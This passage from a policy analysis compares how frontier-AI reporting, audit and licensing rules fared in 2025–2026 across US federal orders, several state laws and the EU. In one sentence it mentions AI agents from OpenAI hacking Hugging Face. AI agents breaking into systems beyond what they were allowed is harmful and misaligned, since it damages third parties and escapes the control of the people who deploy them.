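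The European Commission was willing to give up even a registration duty that takes companies very little time. To reduce paperwork, its original proposal would have spared companies from registering systems that they had themselves judged not to be high-risk. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted to put that duty back.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, a requirement California had decided against. No other American state had made such audits compulsory. Under the classification used for the other laws, an audit is a substantive safety duty, although much of its value lies in checking what the company reports.

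The Illinois law makes it hard to argue that only information duties can pass. California's lawmakers had removed a similar requirement less than a year earlier, so what legislatures will pass can change quickly. The incidents that summer probably don't explain the change, because Illinois legislators normally finish their spring session by the end of May and had probably voted before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July.

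Earlier laws may have made the audits easier to accept. Large developers already had to write safety frameworks for California and were preparing to do so for New York, so auditors could compare a company's conduct with its framework. The start date also helped, because companies will not have to pay for an audit until 2028 and can lobby for changes before then. Illinois is therefore a good example of a heavier duty that was easy enough to pass, but it is too early to tell whether the duty will last.

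### From dropped reports to withdrawn models

In 2026 the Trump administration also wanted to know about powerful models before their release. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Trump had planned to sign an order on 21 May but pulled back, worried that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness. He signed a similar order on 2 June.

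Trump's executive order told officials to design a voluntary framework by 1 August. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, says developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release, a disclaimer that Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called critical.

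Trump's new order has no compute threshold. As Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains, officials will use a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities and decide which ones to cover. That should reflect a model's danger better than a count of operations. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* considers the order a stronger basis for reviewing models than Biden's. But developers will have to ask the government whether a model is covered, whereas they can work out for themselves whether it exceeds 10^26 operations.

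Ten days after the signing, the administration went much further. According to Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, it forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models off the market on 12 June, with the Commerce Department relying on export controls. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using one of the models, Claude Fable 5. Export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so a company that can't check every user's nationality may have to cut off everyone. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

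Next, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* quotes the company's view that this should not "become the long-term default". The same day, Anthropic said that Commerce had cleared it to release its other withdrawn model, Mythos 5, to a small group of approved organisations.

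The disclaimer in the June order gave companies little protection, because it covered only powers under that section and the Commerce Department used a different law. A company that has seen the government remove a competitor's product has good reason to ask before releasing its own, even if no law requires it. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a de facto licensing regime, and so did the progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

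According to the Center for American Progress, officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) pointed out in October that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or who could read it. BIS's proposed rule had at least specified what would trigger a notice, when it was due and how long companies had to answer.

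This sequence weakens two opposing arguments. Opponents of the 2023 duty feared that reports would lead to permission requirements, but the federal government restricted models almost 17 months after scrapping the reports. Companies that welcomed the revocation still faced government intervention. The paperwork under BIS's quarterly rule would have been a small burden compared with losing two leading products for 19 days. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that by late June some people in the industry were yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation.

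The old reports would not necessarily have prevented the withdrawals. Officials could not have learned from a notice about compute how well the models could hack. The red-team results under the 2023 order did cover software vulnerabilities, so officials might have learned of the problem earlier and asked for a narrower fix. But developers may have been sharing such results voluntarily. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a government that intervened company by company without clear rules, and better information would not necessarily have led to clearer ones.

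### Which causes the cases can separate

The main cases differ in several ways at once.

| Measure | Main duties | Legal form | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reports, 2023 | Information, including test results | Executive order | Revoked in under 15 months |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Safety duties and audits | Statute | Vetoed |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Mostly information | Statute | In force |
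| New York RAISE Act | Mostly information, after a release ban was dropped | Statute | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU model rules | A notice and safety duties | Statute | Kept in the 2026 amendments |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Information and audits | Statute | Signed, with audits from 2028 |
| Federal framework, 2026 | Voluntary access to models | Executive order | In use, but unpublished |

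The two California bills provide the clearest evidence that the burden on companies matters, and New York's negotiations also support this. Illinois and the EU show that a heavy burden does not always defeat a duty. At most, then, these cases suggest that an undecided governor is more likely to sign a bill that burdens companies less.

Legal form matters mainly for keeping a duty. Trump could end the federal reports with a signature because an executive order had created them, but repealing a statute would have required Congress. Orders can survive a change of president, as did two that Trump initially left in place, but a president can revoke them very easily.

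The effect of party is almost impossible to separate from the effect of legal form. The federal duty rested on a Democratic president's order, which his Republican successor revoked. The three state laws are all statutes from states where Democrats held the governorship and the legislature. A federal statute on AI reporting, or a similar law in a Republican state, would help separate the two effects. The events of June 2026 rule out the simplest partisan explanation, that Republicans oppose controls on AI, because a Republican administration imposed tighter control over particular models than Biden's order had.

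The effect of requiring test results along with compute notices is also uncertain. Mace and others objected strongly to handing over test results. But Mace also objected to notifying the government of plans, and McMorris Rodgers's complaint about permission would have applied to a notice without test results too. California and New York both passed laws that include confidential reports on risk, so combining the duties does not always prevent a law from passing. No American government has tried requiring reports of training compute alone, which would be the proper test.

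State duties face a particular risk because Congress can override them. Pillsbury (2026) noted in June that a bipartisan draft bill would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily block some state AI laws. The Justice Department had also joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. That law imposes more than reporting duties, but in December 2025 xAI also sued California over a law that requires developers only to publish summaries of their training data.

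Public alarm may be the strongest cause, though it is the hardest to measure. Biden's order came less than a year after ChatGPT had made AI an everyday worry. In under a year and a half, security fears moved Trump from promising to get out of the industry's way to having two models withdrawn. Alarming incidents were also the most likely reason for the timing of New York's RAISE Act 2.0. Alarm makes new rules easier to pass, but in 2026 it led to demands for outside checks, early access and the power to stop a model, which a report on training compute can't satisfy.
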